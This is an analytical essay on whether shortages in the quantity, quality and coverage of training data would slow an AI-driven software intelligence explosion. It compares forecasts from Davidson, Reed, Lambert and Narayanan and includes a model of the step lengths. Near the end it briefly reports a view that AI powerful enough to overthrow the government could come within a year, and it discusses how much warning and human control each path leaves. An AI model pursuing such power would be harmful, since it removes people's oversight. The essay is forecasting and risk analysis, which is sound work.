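AI has to learn to do AI research before an intelligence explosion can begin. Forethought thinks shortages in the quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. A shortage in the coverage of data could add a significant delay if skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to other tasks.

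The explosion begins at roughly the point where a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Using both might then be like having ten times as much research labour. If labour and compute each account for half of software progress, software would improve about three times (√10) as fast. Forethought estimates that AI progress as a whole would then be about twice as fast. On these very rough numbers, the 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic is already close to the point where the explosion begins.

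Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to matter much during the explosion, because software progress reduces the need for data and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. But data quality will be harder to improve once it passes the human level.

Davidson also describes a coverage problem called the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer, the network design behind most language models, because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs involving it. If an AI invented an equally important design, nobody would have written about it yet. Adding the AI's own paper to the training data would help only a little, because models learn poorly from a few documents. An AI could therefore match human researchers on the techniques it learned from human writing but fall behind them on the techniques it invents.

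To teach AI an unfamiliar design, a developer could have AI write a large and varied collection of examples, or find methods that learn from fewer examples. Either takes time and compute. The developer could avoid unfamiliar designs, but would then miss some of the best ideas. Once AI can learn a new technique as efficiently as people do, this extra work will no longer be needed.

The tax may be smaller than Davidson expects, since frontier models already learn some unfamiliar programming libraries and puzzle games within a prompt. But a new way of training AI is much harder to understand than either, so this is only a modest reason for optimism.

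After an intelligence explosion, AI would still have to learn the rest of the economy's jobs. Davidson thinks that by then it will learn from real-world data at least as efficiently as people do. Better training methods, learning within a prompt, synthetic data or an entirely new approach could make this possible. His argument depends on such methods transferring from digital tasks to other kinds of work.

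Learning methods have transferred to new domains before. Researchers developed the transformer for language, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved without any need for algebra or accounting, yet people can learn both. AI developers could do better than evolution, because they can measure how well a method transfers and keep adjusting it.

But a method can work in a new field and still need a lot of data there. The transformer works for robots, but robotics companies still have far too little data to train robots that can do most household jobs. Davidson's conclusion holds only if the ability to learn from few examples also transfers to new fields. Humans show that this is possible, but no AI system has yet done it across a wide range of physical and social work.

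Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, and expects AI to learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year after the explosion.

### Does each step still get shorter?

Davidson's claim that the explosion would keep accelerating assumes that losing human data handicaps every advance about equally. The table compares a constant handicap with two that grow. Without a data shortage, each step takes two thirds as long as the previous one. All figures are in months.

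| Step | No shortage | Constant 50% handicap | Handicap factor grows 1.25-fold per step | Handicap factor grows 1.5-fold per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 12.5 | 18 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10.4 | 18 |
| Total | 29 | 43 | 56 | 72 |

The steps keep getting shorter unless the handicap factor grows 1.5-fold with each step. Over four steps, Davidson's guess of at most a doubling is consistent with the first two handicaps but not the third.

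A weaker explosion could tolerate much less growth in the handicap. Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether this number is above or below one. To double software, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). But if AI does the research, the previous doubling has also made research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

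2^(1/r) / 2

The steps in the table correspond to an r of about 2.4. If r were 1.2, each step would take 89 per cent as long as the one before, and a handicap that grew by only 12 per cent per step would cancel the acceleration. GovAI found that efficiency is improving at close to the minimum rate, which suggests that effects this small could matter.

A lack of better data could also reduce r. Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software with past growth in research effort, and Forethought accepts that better data may explain a large part of the measured growth in software. If Patel and Han's proportions held for large models and training text stopped improving, software progress would slow from threefold to 1.46-fold a year, about a third of the original rate on a logarithmic scale. An r of 2.4 would then fall to about 0.8, and each step would take longer than the last.

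This is an extreme case because it assumes that neither people nor AI could improve training text further. Davidson expects improvement above the human ceiling to be harder but still possible. The calculation still shows that a constant handicap is not enough to guarantee acceleration. The estimate of r must also hold in a world where people no longer supply the better data.

There are several reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap in AI research. Researchers can measure loss or test a program however advanced the AI becomes, and progress in mathematics sped up after AI went beyond what people had proved. The paradigm tax would probably grow at first, as new techniques became less like those in human writing. But it could not grow forever, because an AI can't lose more help than it got from that writing.

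Forethought also describes a case in which progress accelerates more than expected. Data may already have been getting harder to improve each year as it approaches the human ceiling. If so, past trends include a small extra slowdown every year that would end once AI passed the ceiling. Davidson thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely, because creating better data from scratch is quite different from collecting what experts already know.

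Outside AI research, a fixed delay often describes the problem better than either kind of handicap. Suppose every step needs an extra three months to collect results from real customers or laboratory cells. Steps of 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months become 15, 11, 8.3 and 6.6. They still get shorter, but they can never take less than three months.

The evidence thus favours a roughly constant handicap in AI research and a fixed delay in work that depends on slow feedback, but it is weak because nobody has measured the handicap directly. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) notes that AI companies hold the data that would settle such questions.

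Holding compute fixed creates a related problem, because some techniques help a lot in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones. Davidson said in the September essay that this could "very plausibly block" an explosion by halving r, but counted it as a compute problem. In late November, Davidson (2026) guessed in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect was small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

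### The case for slow, broad deployment

Other researchers think AI can become generally capable only by working in the world, one field at a time. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed applies this view to AI research. That research includes running huge computer clusters, coordinating dozens of projects and making chips, and much of the knowledge it requires has never been written down.

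Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. Developers would need months of recordings before they could start training. Their first attempt would fail, and they would need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed thinks such delays would add several years to the intelligence explosion.

Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, reports a similar difficulty. The company builds practice environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. Designing the tasks takes specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. McIntyre warned that anyone who tries to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

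Self-driving cars are the main historical example. Like AlphaZero, they improved through repeated practice, but they took decades instead of hours because each round had to be safe and practical on real roads. Simulated practice helps little until a model has enough real data to simulate the environment well.

This argument is strong for surgery or driving, where mistakes hurt people, but weaker for software research, where a failed experiment does little harm. AI companies also have full access to the setting where an AI would do this research, so they can see its mistakes and design training to correct them. Chip-making is closer to surgery in this respect, but a software intelligence explosion doesn't need better chips.

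*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) takes a position between these two. Lambert expects models to be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. Experiments would become much easier, but the resulting models would not be "dramatically different in nature". In the tree, this would count as steady progress, even though AI would have transformed much of AI research.

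Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, also doubts that automating research tasks would cause a sudden change. AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but he expects people to keep doing the essential, hard-to-define work between those tasks. He compares this to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code. These companies release new versions moderately faster but still need human engineers.

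### How much warning each path gives

If AI progress depends on collecting data field by field, the public should have warning of it, because developers would have to hire experts, negotiate for company records and put cameras on workers. Each industry could also learn from what had happened in others. Transformer reports that people who hold this view expect the remaining advances to take perhaps five years, or perhaps 20 or more. Narayanan adds that a continuing need for human work would help people stay in control.

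A software intelligence explosion would give much less warning, because most of it would happen inside a few companies and the first signs would be in their internal records. For example, Patel cites Anthropic's report that its Claude models led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Outsiders learned this only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

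Davidson thinks data problems would not add much time. His guess is that they would at most double the length of the explosion, so if it would otherwise take one year, society would have at most one more.

Reed and Davidson would also interpret the same evidence differently. If an AI can't do a bookkeeper's job, Reed would take this as a sign that it still lacks necessary practice and that general superintelligence is some way off. Davidson would find it much less reassuring, because AI might learn to do AI research first and bookkeeping soon afterwards. Tests of ordinary office work are therefore a poor early warning of an intelligence explosion, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research would be more useful.

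A stall could end abruptly, even though it would seem to give society the most time. If models had levelled off only because nobody knew how to make them learn from less data, a single discovery could restart progress. Developers might keep building data centres during the stall. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, after three years they would have 125 times as much to use on the new method.
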